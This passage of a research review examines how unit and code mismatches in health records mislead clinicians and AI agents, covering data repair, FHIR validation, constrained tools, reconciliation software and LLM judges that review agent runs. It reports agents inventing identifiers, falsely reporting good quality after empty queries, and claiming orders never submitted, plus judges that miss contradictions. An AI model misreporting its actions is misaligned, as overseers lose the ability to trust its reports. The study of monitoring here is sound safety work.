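These methods choose the most likely explanation for a strange number, which is usually that the patient is unremarkable. That makes them good for research but risky in treatment, where unusual patients need the most attention.

Kappa light chains, for example, are antibody fragments whose level can rise steeply in myeloma, a blood cancer. The cancer method accepts values from 0.1 to 5,000 mg/L, with a median of 68.7 mg/L. Suppose a record gives 3 g/L. The value is 3,000 mg/L if the unit is right, or 3 mg/L if someone typed "g" for "mg". Both are within the range, so a rule that selects the value closer to the median would choose 3 mg/L. If the patient's level was really 3,000 mg/L, the repair would remove a sign of disease from the record.

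*Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* applied a similar rule to blood sugar. The researchers interpreted a recorded glucose of 45 as 4.5 mmol/L with the decimal point missing, and stored it as 81 mg/dL, which is normal. They were probably right, since 4.5 mmol/L is a common fasting level. But if the 45 was in mg/dL, the patient had dangerously low blood sugar.

Suppose a study has 10,000 glucose results, and the rule wrongly changes five true readings of 45 to 81. The average rises by 5 × 36 ÷ 10,000, or 0.018 mg/dL, which no researcher would notice. But the five patients' records no longer show the low readings that should have prompted someone to act. N3C's removal of values outside the accepted range carries a similar risk, because a researcher can do without a few extreme results but a doctor may need them.

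Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson say that their method is not meant for decisions at the point of care. An agent might not know this if it received only the repaired value. The method records every change, along with the original code, unit and number. A hospital that adopted it could show both the original and repaired readings and have someone call the laboratory when the two would lead to different treatment.

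### Valid records that a search tool cannot find

Data would need less repair if sources sent them in the agreed form, and Germany has tried to find out why sources don't. Its Medical Informatics Initiative, with more than €400 million in funding, makes records from university hospitals available for research. Hospitals convert their data to FHIR using a common set of profiles, which are lists of extra rules, such as which fields are compulsory and which codes are allowed. Researchers then use a national portal to count suitable patients, such as those with a certain cancer and a certain blood count.

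In *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement*, Rosenau, Behrend and colleagues (2024) wrote down the portal's assumptions as a stricter set of profiles. Twenty hospitals then ran ordinary FHIR checking software on samples of up to 500 records per profile. A record could fail to meet the FHIR standard, the national profiles, or the portal's assumptions.

Some records broke the national rules, for instance because a medicine's administration had no status. Other records were acceptable at the first two levels, yet the portal could not find them:

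- Five of the 20 hospitals wrote procedure codes with capital letters, while the portal searched for lower-case ones.
- The national profiles allow six ways to record that a patient was prescribed or took a medicine, and the portal could read only one. It looked for the medicine in a separate resource, the opposite of the agent that looked for famotidine only in the prescription itself.

Patient consent caused a related problem. Some hospitals listed only the broadest permission a patient had given, thinking it included the narrower ones. The portal searched for the narrower permissions, so it left those patients out.

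Laboratory units caused the most trouble. Rosenau and colleagues found 368 LOINC codes for which at least one hospital's unit differed from the expected one. In 59 cases, the only difference was whether litre was written "l" or "L". Some hospitals in eastern Germany used older units such as "Gpt/L", which the standard notation does not include. The researchers estimated that simple measures, such as correcting capitalisation and converting between multiples of ten, would resolve 298 of the 368 (81%).

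That is an estimate of what hospitals could fix. Some hospitals did correct errors and reran the check, and Rosenau and colleagues report improvement but give no figures. They would prefer hospitals to convert units at the source, but warn that conversion software would need thorough quality control and might need approval as a medical device.

The project also exposed a contradiction in the instructions. A comment on one field allowed units from other code systems, but the rule for that field accepted only one, so a hospital that followed the comment failed the check.

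### Testing what the reader understands

The German check was stricter than most because it also covered what the portal could use. An ordinary validity test checks only whether a message has the required fields and permitted codes, and VA and Oracle's test plan had a similar limit. Luu and colleagues note that successful exchange requires both transferring data accurately and recognizing comparable tests.

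A test of understanding follows a fictional patient's results from the source system to whoever uses them. Suppose the source laboratory reports magnesium in mEq/L, with a normal range of 1.4–1.8, and the receiving hospital uses mg/dL, with a normal range of 1.7–2.2. The tester enters the results below and sends them through the real interface. A doctor or an agent at the receiving hospital then has to say what each result means and whether it calls for treatment.

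| Entered at the source | Correct reading | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 mEq/L | About 1.9 mg/dL, normal | 1.6 mg/dL, low |
| 2.1 mEq/L | About 2.6 mg/dL, high | 2.1 mg/dL, normal |
| 1.6, no unit or range | Unit unknown | The receiver assumes mg/dL |
| 1.6 mEq/L, sampled Monday, issued Wednesday | Monday's level | Wednesday's level |
| 1.6 mEq/L, later withdrawn | No usable result | The result still counts as final |

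All of these results can be sent in a valid FHIR message. The numbers must be chosen so that the correct and incorrect readings lead to different conclusions. The first row would expose an unnecessary dose, and the second a missed high level.

Testing unit conversion on one substance is not enough, either. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the factor between mmol/L and mg/dL as 18 for glucose but 11.312 for creatinine, so software that wrongly applied 18 to everything would pass a test that used only glucose.

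Such tests take a lot of work because someone has to repeat them whenever either system changes. If forty hospitals exchange data directly, there are 40 × 39, or 1,560, one-way connections to test. If they all translate to and from one agreed form, there are only 80 translations to test, one in each direction for each hospital. This reduction is the best practical argument for shared profiles, though they don't guarantee understanding.

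### Tools that accept only known names

The same agreements can be built into the tools an agent uses. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an experiment at Siemens with simulated factories. When asked about faults at a bonding station, an agent queried the database for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The database returned nothing, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. The station had the most recorded faults on the line that week.

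Chethan then gave 72 everyday questions to the model Qwen3-32B across six simulated sites, such as an aircraft parts factory and a drug factory. In one condition, the agent could enter any text as an identifier. In the other, the tool accepted only identifiers from that site's ontology, a structured description of the site's equipment, products and fault codes and how they relate.

With free text, the agent invented an identifier in 31 of 72 cases (43%) and answered 14 questions correctly. With the restricted tool, it invented none and answered all 72 correctly. The article is unclear about the remaining free-text failures. Its table counts 27 empty results separately from the invented identifiers, but its text attributes the empty results to those identifiers.

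Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values would probably have prevented most of the errors. The experiment did not compare the ontology with such a list, or with showing the model a few valid examples. Most sites had only six stations, and none of the data came from a real factory. Writing one site's ontology took four to eight hours, plus one to three days of research into the industry.

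A hospital could build similar tools. When the agent searched for breathing rate with a LOINC code but the hospital used a local one, such a tool would have returned a list of valid codes instead of an empty result. An ordering tool could also reject a number without a unit.

But a tool like this checks only that a name exists. VA's wrong drug identifiers were all real, so they would have passed. In Chethan's example, S4 is the bonding station in the aircraft factory and a tablet press in the drug factory. An agent working across both would need the tool to track which factory's S4 it meant. Chethan's design does require every agent in a session to use the same version of the ontology, so one agent would not use old definitions while another used new ones.

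### Making an agent read the description first

Few institutions have an ontology of their data, and an agent given one may ignore it. In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems. One agent explores the files and proposes what each field means and which fields in different files correspond. A second agent tests these proposals against the data. When a third agent later answers questions, the software blocks it from opening a file until it has read the description of that file's fields.

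They tested this on KramaBench, which has 104 questions over about 1,700 real files from 24 sources. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their system scored 73.0, against 62.2 for the best of five other agent designs. The gain was similar with MiMo-V2.6-Pro (68.5 against 58.1) but small with GPT-6-Luna (53.0 against 49.7). On a second benchmark, about forming scientific hypotheses, their system also scored highest with all three models, but no score exceeded 17.3 out of 100.

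A simple agent scored 56.4 without the ontology and 60.9 when it could read the ontology but did not have to. The score rose to 73.0 when controls limited which data the agent could use, so most of the improvement came from those limits. This may help explain why documentation did so little for the agents that Ma and colleagues tested, since nothing made those agents apply it.

The quality of the description also matters. On the second benchmark, an automatically generated ontology that recorded little more than column headings gave no improvement over the simple agent.

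Zhang and colleagues admit that the second agent can confirm only that a description is consistent with the data, and the description may still differ from the field's meaning in the source system. For example, a column of magnesium results with no unit may be consistent with both mEq/L and mg/dL. An agent that guessed wrong would write the guess into the ontology, where every later agent would read it. Somebody at the laboratory has to supply the meaning of a field like this. The system has so far been tested only on benchmarks.

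### Mappings that a model proposes within fixed rules

Bosch already uses language models to match vehicle records from different catalogues. *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (Monka, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Fiat Panda whose engine is listed as 1000 cc in one catalogue and 1.0 L in the other. The system first excludes candidates that break its rules, for example that engine sizes must be equal after conversion and production years must overlap. It then ranks the remaining candidates by similarity, and the model may choose only from that shortlist.

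They built a deliberately hard test with about 12,000 possible matches, in which the entry with the most similar name was always wrong. The scores below are for 120 records, with F1 again running from 0 to 1:

| What the system used | F1 | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 0.19 | 69.2% |
| Only the relevant fields | 0.32 | 55.0% |
| Relevant fields with converted units | 0.08 | 66.7% |
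| The same, with impossible candidates removed | 0.66 | 26.7% |

The score with the rules was 0.66, compared with 0.32 for the best result without them, which is a large improvement. Monka and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.08, but the comparison with 0.32 is fairer. Converting the units did not help until software also enforced the result.

Using a larger model did not make up for removing the rules. Without them, only about 10% of the choices by three models of different sizes satisfied the constraints. With them, every choice did, but only because the software discards any that breaks a rule. If the rules eliminate every candidate, the system drops rules one at a time until some candidates remain. A match can therefore satisfy all the remaining rules and still be wrong, as more than a quarter of the matches in the test were.

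On real catalogues for seven makes of car, the average F1 was 0.70, and the system missed at least one correct match for about a third of the records. In a small comparison, it reduced an expert's work from 10.5 days per make to 1.5, which is useful if people can correct the matches later. A hospital could not let an agent prescribe from a drug mapping with that error rate, but a pharmacist might find the mapping useful as a first draft.

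The models were good at picking which fields to compare but bad at writing the conversions. For one make, the model left out the conversion from cubic centimetres to litres. For another, it invented a substitution that broke the match on an engine code that had matched perfectly. Software caught both errors by testing the proposed rules on records whose correct matches were known, and an expert then had to supply the missing conversion.

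One catalogue also contained a semantic mismatch in the strict sense, because some of its internal codes referred to different vehicles in the other catalogue. The rule on codes therefore kept the wrong candidates and removed the right ones. The system now also compares names, and if even the best remaining candidate has a very different name, it ignores the code and searches again.

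## Checks before an agent acts: reconciliation, rules and second models

Shared codes and tested mappings remove many mismatches, but some still reach the person or agent who uses the data. Just before anyone acts, a clinician can compare several records, software can test a value against a rule, or a second AI model can review the agent's work. Hospitals have long relied on the first two checks, so there is a fair amount of evidence on both.

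### Fewer discrepancies, but no clear fall in injuries

Hospitals in the US and Canada must reconcile patients' medication lists to gain accreditation. Software can help by gathering the lists and displaying them together. Coustasse (2026), in *When Records Do Not Connect*, reports that such tools reduce unintended discrepancies by about 45%. The figure comes from *Impact of electronic medication reconciliation interventions on medication discrepancies at hospital transitions* (Mekonnen, Abebe and colleagues, 2016), a review of ten studies.

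The 45% is the fall in the share of medicines with a discrepancy, and it comes from four studies that each compared a hospital before and after it introduced a tool. The share fell from 3.5% to 1.8% in one Spanish hospital and from 90% to 47% on an American surgical ward. Mekonnen and colleagues found no significant fall in the share of patients with at least one discrepancy, or in the number of discrepancies per patient.

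The review doesn't show that the tools prevented injuries. One Spanish study reported that severe errors fell from 5.3% to 2.4% of medicines, but only five of the ten studies assessed severity, and most of the discrepancies they assessed were minor. Another study counted injuries caused by discrepancies and found no difference, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

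A trial in Montreal later measured injuries directly. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, randomly assigned four hospital units, with 3,491 patients, to use reconciliation software or continue as usual. The software worked in three steps:

1. It fetched from the provincial insurer a list of the drugs that pharmacies had dispensed to the patient in the past three months.
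2. It lined these up with the hospital's drugs. Staff had to continue, change or stop every drug before they could finalise a prescription.
3. At discharge, it faxed the changes and the reasons for them to the patient's own doctors and pharmacies.

| Share of patients with | Software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended discrepancy | 26.4% | 56.0% |
| A drug left out | 7.9% | 42.9% |
| A duplicated treatment | 2.4% | 10.1% |
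| An unintended dose change | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| An injury from a medicine within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The difference in injuries was not significant. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that pharmacists and family doctors may have corrected the discrepancies in time, or that most discrepancies were harmless. In the formula (1 − *c*) × *h*, the first explanation corresponds to a high *c* and the second to a low *h*. The trial's results don't show which is correct.

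The study also doesn't prove that reconciliation is useless. After adjustment, its results are compatible with anywhere from a third to about one and a half times the usual odds of injury. With only four units, the two groups differed a good deal, because one surgical unit treated heart conditions and the other treated chest conditions, including many cancers.

The fall in discrepancies may also be exaggerated. Doctors who used the software had to give a reason for each change, while on the other units a change with no written reason counted as unintended. The software also drew on the insurer's list, which was the standard for counting discrepancies, so both the software and the count would have missed a medicine that wasn't on the list.

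*Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China* found a similar pattern. At discharge, 65.7% of patients in the pharmacist-led group had a discrepancy, compared with 79.8% in the control group, but the readmission rates were nearly the same.

### Overridden alerts and double-checks that are not independent

Reconciliation takes time, so hospitals also use software that warns about dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives a pooled override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

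Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of the alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

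Other hospitals had worse results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave, but it doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient.

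The effect on patients is again unclear. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. Drug interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that a doctor changed a prescription, but they did not significantly reduce harmful interactions.

An agent would not tire of alerts as a doctor does, but it would still have to judge which ones matter for a particular patient. If it obeyed every alert, it would withhold many treatments that patients need.

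Having a second person check the work is another common safeguard. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose.

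The nurses' compulsory double-checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors, and each took 6.4 minutes on average. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. They may have paid more attention when they had a reason to check, but more careful nurses may also have been more likely to volunteer.

Many hospitals cannot consistently carry out compulsory double-checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which nurses performed between about 50% and almost 100% of them. Nurses skipped checks for reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. VA's clinicians, whose manual checks could require 15 comparisons for one order, probably faced similar pressures.

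### Ranges, required units and earlier values

Rules don't get tired or interrupted, but each can use only the information its author gave it.

A range rule catches impossible values. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* reports weights from 1.8 to 477 kg for women in Canadian primary care records, and any sensible range would exclude both. Smaller errors need a narrower range, which the software can set if it has more information about the patient. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes ordering software for children that compares each weight with a growth curve and warns if it is below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th. Suppose a five-year-old's weight is recorded as 40 pounds, about 18 kg, and the receiving system reads the 40 as kilograms. A range that also covers adults would accept 40 kg, but the growth curve would flag it. The curve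 would also flag about 6% of the children in the population used to build it, even if their records were correct.

A required-unit rule rejects any number that arrives without a unit, so it would stop the magnesium result of 1.6 that had lost its mEq/L. But it doesn't check whether the unit is correct, and it may even cause an error if a person or an agent enters a default unit just to get past it. One of the Swiss incidents involved such a default, "pieces", for an injected blood thinner. A safer rule would accept "unit unknown" but block any calculation that uses that number.

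A delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one:

change (%) = 100 × (new result − previous result) ÷ previous result

Delta-check software flags a lab result if it differs from the patient's previous result by more than a set limit. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro derived limits for 19 tests from the 5th and 95th percentiles of changes between consecutive routine results, so about one in ten of those changes falls outside the limits (*Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, 2021).

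*Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, points out that a large change may mean that the patient's condition has changed or that something is wrong with the sample. A flag doesn't show which explanation is right. The rule works best for tests that vary little from day to day in one person. It is poorly suited to troponin, where doctors are looking for a rapid rise.

Delta checks also depend on the earlier result being right. If a patient's magnesium was correctly recorded as 1.9 mg/dL and the next result is misread as 1.6, the apparent fall is 16%, which a strict limit would flag. If the receiving system has misread every result from that laboratory, all the values are wrong by the same factor and the change looks normal. An agent collecting a patient's first result from a new hospital has no earlier result from there to compare it with.

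Checking several test results together can work better than checking each one alone. *Clinlabomics* reports on a model that examined whole sets of blood chemistry results to find samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. It considerably outperformed delta checks on single tests, although the labelling errors were simulated.

### 416 planted errors

The obvious next step is to have a second AI model review the agent's work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six such judges, all open-weight models, by planting errors in records of what agents had done:

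1. Two agents worked through 315 tasks in a simulated EHR, such as looking up a result or ordering potassium.
2. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules. Where no suitable run existed, which was usual for medication orders, a script supplied a correct one. This gave 193 correct runs.
3. Ghafouri copied these runs and put one error into each copy, making 416 faulty runs of eight types. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal.
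4. Each judge reviewed the correct and faulty runs separately and decided whether each contained an error.

A judge that flagged everything would catch every planted error and be useless. Ghafouri therefore uses paired discrimination, which compares a judge's verdicts on each faulty run and its correct original. Among *n* pairs, let *b*₁₀ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and *b*₀₁ the number in which it flags only the original:

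Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) ÷ *n*

This score is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of originals flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. One that flags 80% of the faulty runs and 5% of their originals scores 0.75. The judges also averaged 0.75 when they saw the full run.

The rules checked the patient's identity, required laboratory tests, doses, reported values, and whether the agent had submitted the orders it claimed to have made. They did much better than the judges on some errors and much worse on others:

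| Planted error | Number | Caught by rules | Caught by the average judge | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Swapped unit, such as mg for mEq | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order that conflicts with the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
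| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never made | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong but valid code | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rules missed every wrong code because none of them tested codes. They caught only 30% of the swapped units, and Ghafouri doesn't explain why. The judges caught nearly all of the wrong codes and swapped units, probably because a model can detect that a code or unit doesn't suit the task without a rule for it.

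Together, the rules and a majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. The dozen or so they missed must all have been misreported values, because the table shows that either the rules or the majority caught every error of the other seven types. The combined detection rate for misreported values was therefore only about 80%.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because every correct run in it had already passed them, so they couldn't raise a false alarm. The rules flagged 25% of the agents' 1,260 original runs, mostly for missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders or actions that the agent claimed to have taken but never submitted.

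Combining all six judges raised discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best individual judges, because they tended to miss the same errors. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges, including the ordinary Gemma, missed none.

### What the judge needs to see

How well a judge performed depended greatly on what it could see. The figures below are averages for the six judges, with the same instruction each time to examine every step:

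| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when it changed the answer | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's queries and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

If an agent skips a laboratory check but still gives the same final answer, no judge, however capable, can tell the faulty run from the correct one by reading only that answer. A judge shown the agent's request for a potassium result but not the EHR's response also can't tell whether the agent misreported the value. For misreported values, adding the EHR's responses raised Δ by 0.64.

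Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. The reasoning may have repeated the wrong value and made it seem more credible, much as hearing a dose from one nurse can influence another nurse's check of it. If so, a judge should reach its verdict from the record before it reads the agent's explanation.

In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge approved the run even though its own explanation described a contradiction between the reported value and the record. A hospital could reduce such failures by having ordinary software block any action for which the judge reports a contradiction, whatever the overall verdict.

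All of these judges could compare the agent's action with a true record, because Ghafouri had altered only the action. In a semantic mismatch, the record is wrong and the action matches it. For example, the magnesium result of 1.6 mEq/L might be labelled mg/dL when it reaches the EHR, and the agent might then order a replacement dose. The agent would have checked the right patient's result and placed an order that fits it, so the rules would probably pass the order, and a judge that read the same record might well approve it. The 100% for swapped units is therefore no evidence that judges would notice this error.

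A fairer test would change the unit in the record, have the agent act on the record as written, and check which judges flag a problem. Some judges could receive only the record, while others could also receive the source laboratory's reference range or a result from another hospital. Ghafouri's study also used only short tasks in one simulated EHR, and none of the judges was a leading closed model.

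### Why most warnings would be false

Even a good judge produces mostly false warnings if errors are rare. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, caught 85% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the correct runs. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 actions, of which 1% are faulty:

- Of the 100 faulty actions, the judge flags 85.
- Of the 9,900 correct actions, it flags about 257.
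- Of the 342 warnings, only 85 are real, or about 25%.

If 5% of the actions were faulty, 63% of the warnings would be real. So as agents improve, a smaller share of the same judge's warnings will be real. A judge that raises fewer false alarms can then be more useful, even if it misses more errors. gpt-oss 20B caught only 71% of the errors, but it wrongly flagged only about 1% of correct runs. If 1% of the actions were faulty, roughly 40% of its warnings would be real.

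A checker may still be useful when only one in four of its warnings is real. If each check took a person 6.4 minutes, as it took the nurses, checking all 10,000 actions would take about 1,067 hours. Checking only the 342 that Gemma flagged would take about 36 hours but miss 15 errors. The larger danger is that reviewers get used to false warnings and dismiss real ones too, as some doctors do with interaction alerts.

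### When the patient contradicts the record

A judge needs a second source to tell that a record is misleading, and the patient is often the best one available. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the health company Verily that checks what patients say in conversation against their FHIR records. The system stores the patient's statements separately and never changes the clinical record, whereas many agents with long-term memory replace an old fact whenever the user says something new.

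One model extracts statements from the conversation, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug. The system then decides whether each statement agrees with the record, contradicts it, adds medically important information missing from it, or is irrelevant. It also considers the age of each entry, so a two-year-old medicine list carries less weight than a recent one, but an old allergy keeps its full weight.

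To test the system, Pugh and colleagues combined 432 real text-message sessions between patients and health coaches with 243 invented ones, each containing a conflict with a synthetic record. The system detected 84.4% of the conflicts when it received correct summaries of the patients' statements and 70.8% when it had to extract the statements itself.

Much of the loss occurred before the system compared anything. A patient's remark about not taking a particular drug might end up in a general note about lifestyle, without the drug's name. Ten conflicts that could have endangered a patient disappeared this way. The system also detected all six allergy conflicts from the correct summaries, but only four from its own summaries of the conversations.

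These results came from GPT-4o. The newer GPT-5.4 detected fewer conflicts, 73.3% with correct summaries and 56.4% without, because it more often classified a statement as consistent or irrelevant. Both sets of figures are slightly high because the system got credit for flagging any discrepancy in the right session. When the system also had to cite a correct entry in the record, GPT-4o's full result fell from 70.8% to 62.6%.

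The system might have helped the VA patient who said "I need more prednisone" when the drug was not on the list, ideally by classifying the remark as a gap and alerting a nurse. But Pugh and colleagues tested only whether the system detects a conflict, and left open what an agent should do next.

### Keeping the original value and holding the action

An agent should store any converted value with its source, the original number, unit and code, and the time of the sample, because it can't investigate a conflict without a record of where each value came from. An entry such as "1.6, no unit sent, read as mg/dL by assumption" lets a judge model or a nurse check the assumption, which would be hidden if the agent stored only "1.6 mg/dL".

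Ghafouri's results indirectly support this practice, since judges found far more errors once they could see what the EHR had returned. Pugh and colleagues kept statements and records apart but did not compare their design with one that merged them, so their detection rates don't show how much the separation contributed.

When sources conflict, the agent can hold the action until someone resolves the conflict. The Montreal software similarly blocked a prescription from being finalised until staff had dealt with every drug. Discrepancies fell by half, but there was no such fall in injuries. The trial tested the hold together with the insurer's drug list and the faxes, so the hold's separate effect is unknown.

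There is better evidence that blocking makes people carry out a check. Ciudad-Gutiérrez, del Valle-Moreno and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Medication Reconciliation Tools Aimed at Healthcare Professionals to Support Medication Reconciliation*, describe an American tool that staff used for fewer than 40% of patients until the hospital added hard-stop reminders. Use then rose to 96%, and the average time from admission to reconciliation fell from 84.5 hours to 9.2. Reminders for another tool, meant for family doctors, raised its use only from 20% to 41%.

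A hold can also do harm by delaying treatment. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *A* the harm it would then do, and *W* the harm that waiting would do if the action is right. Holding is better when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

For a slightly low magnesium result in a patient without symptoms, *W* is close to zero, so even a small doubt justifies a call to the laboratory. For a patient with sepsis and conflicting allergy records, waiting hours for another hospital's answer could be fatal. The doctor may instead be able to choose an antibiotic that neither record rules out.

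The agent also can't hold an action for every difference it finds. Pugh and colleagues' system reported about 187 gaps in the 432 real coaching sessions, even though they had added no conflicts to them. A manual review confirmed that the gaps involved real medical matters, such as symptoms and medication changes, but most of them probably didn't need an immediate answer. A hospital would have to decide which conflicts block an action and which can wait for the next appointment.

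It would also have to name someone to resolve each hold, preferably at the institution that recorded the value, and specify what happens if no one answers. Robodebt put the burden of proof on the people whose records conflicted, and could treat their silence as grounds for a debt. An agent that can't get an answer should pass the unresolved conflict to a clinician, with both original values attached.
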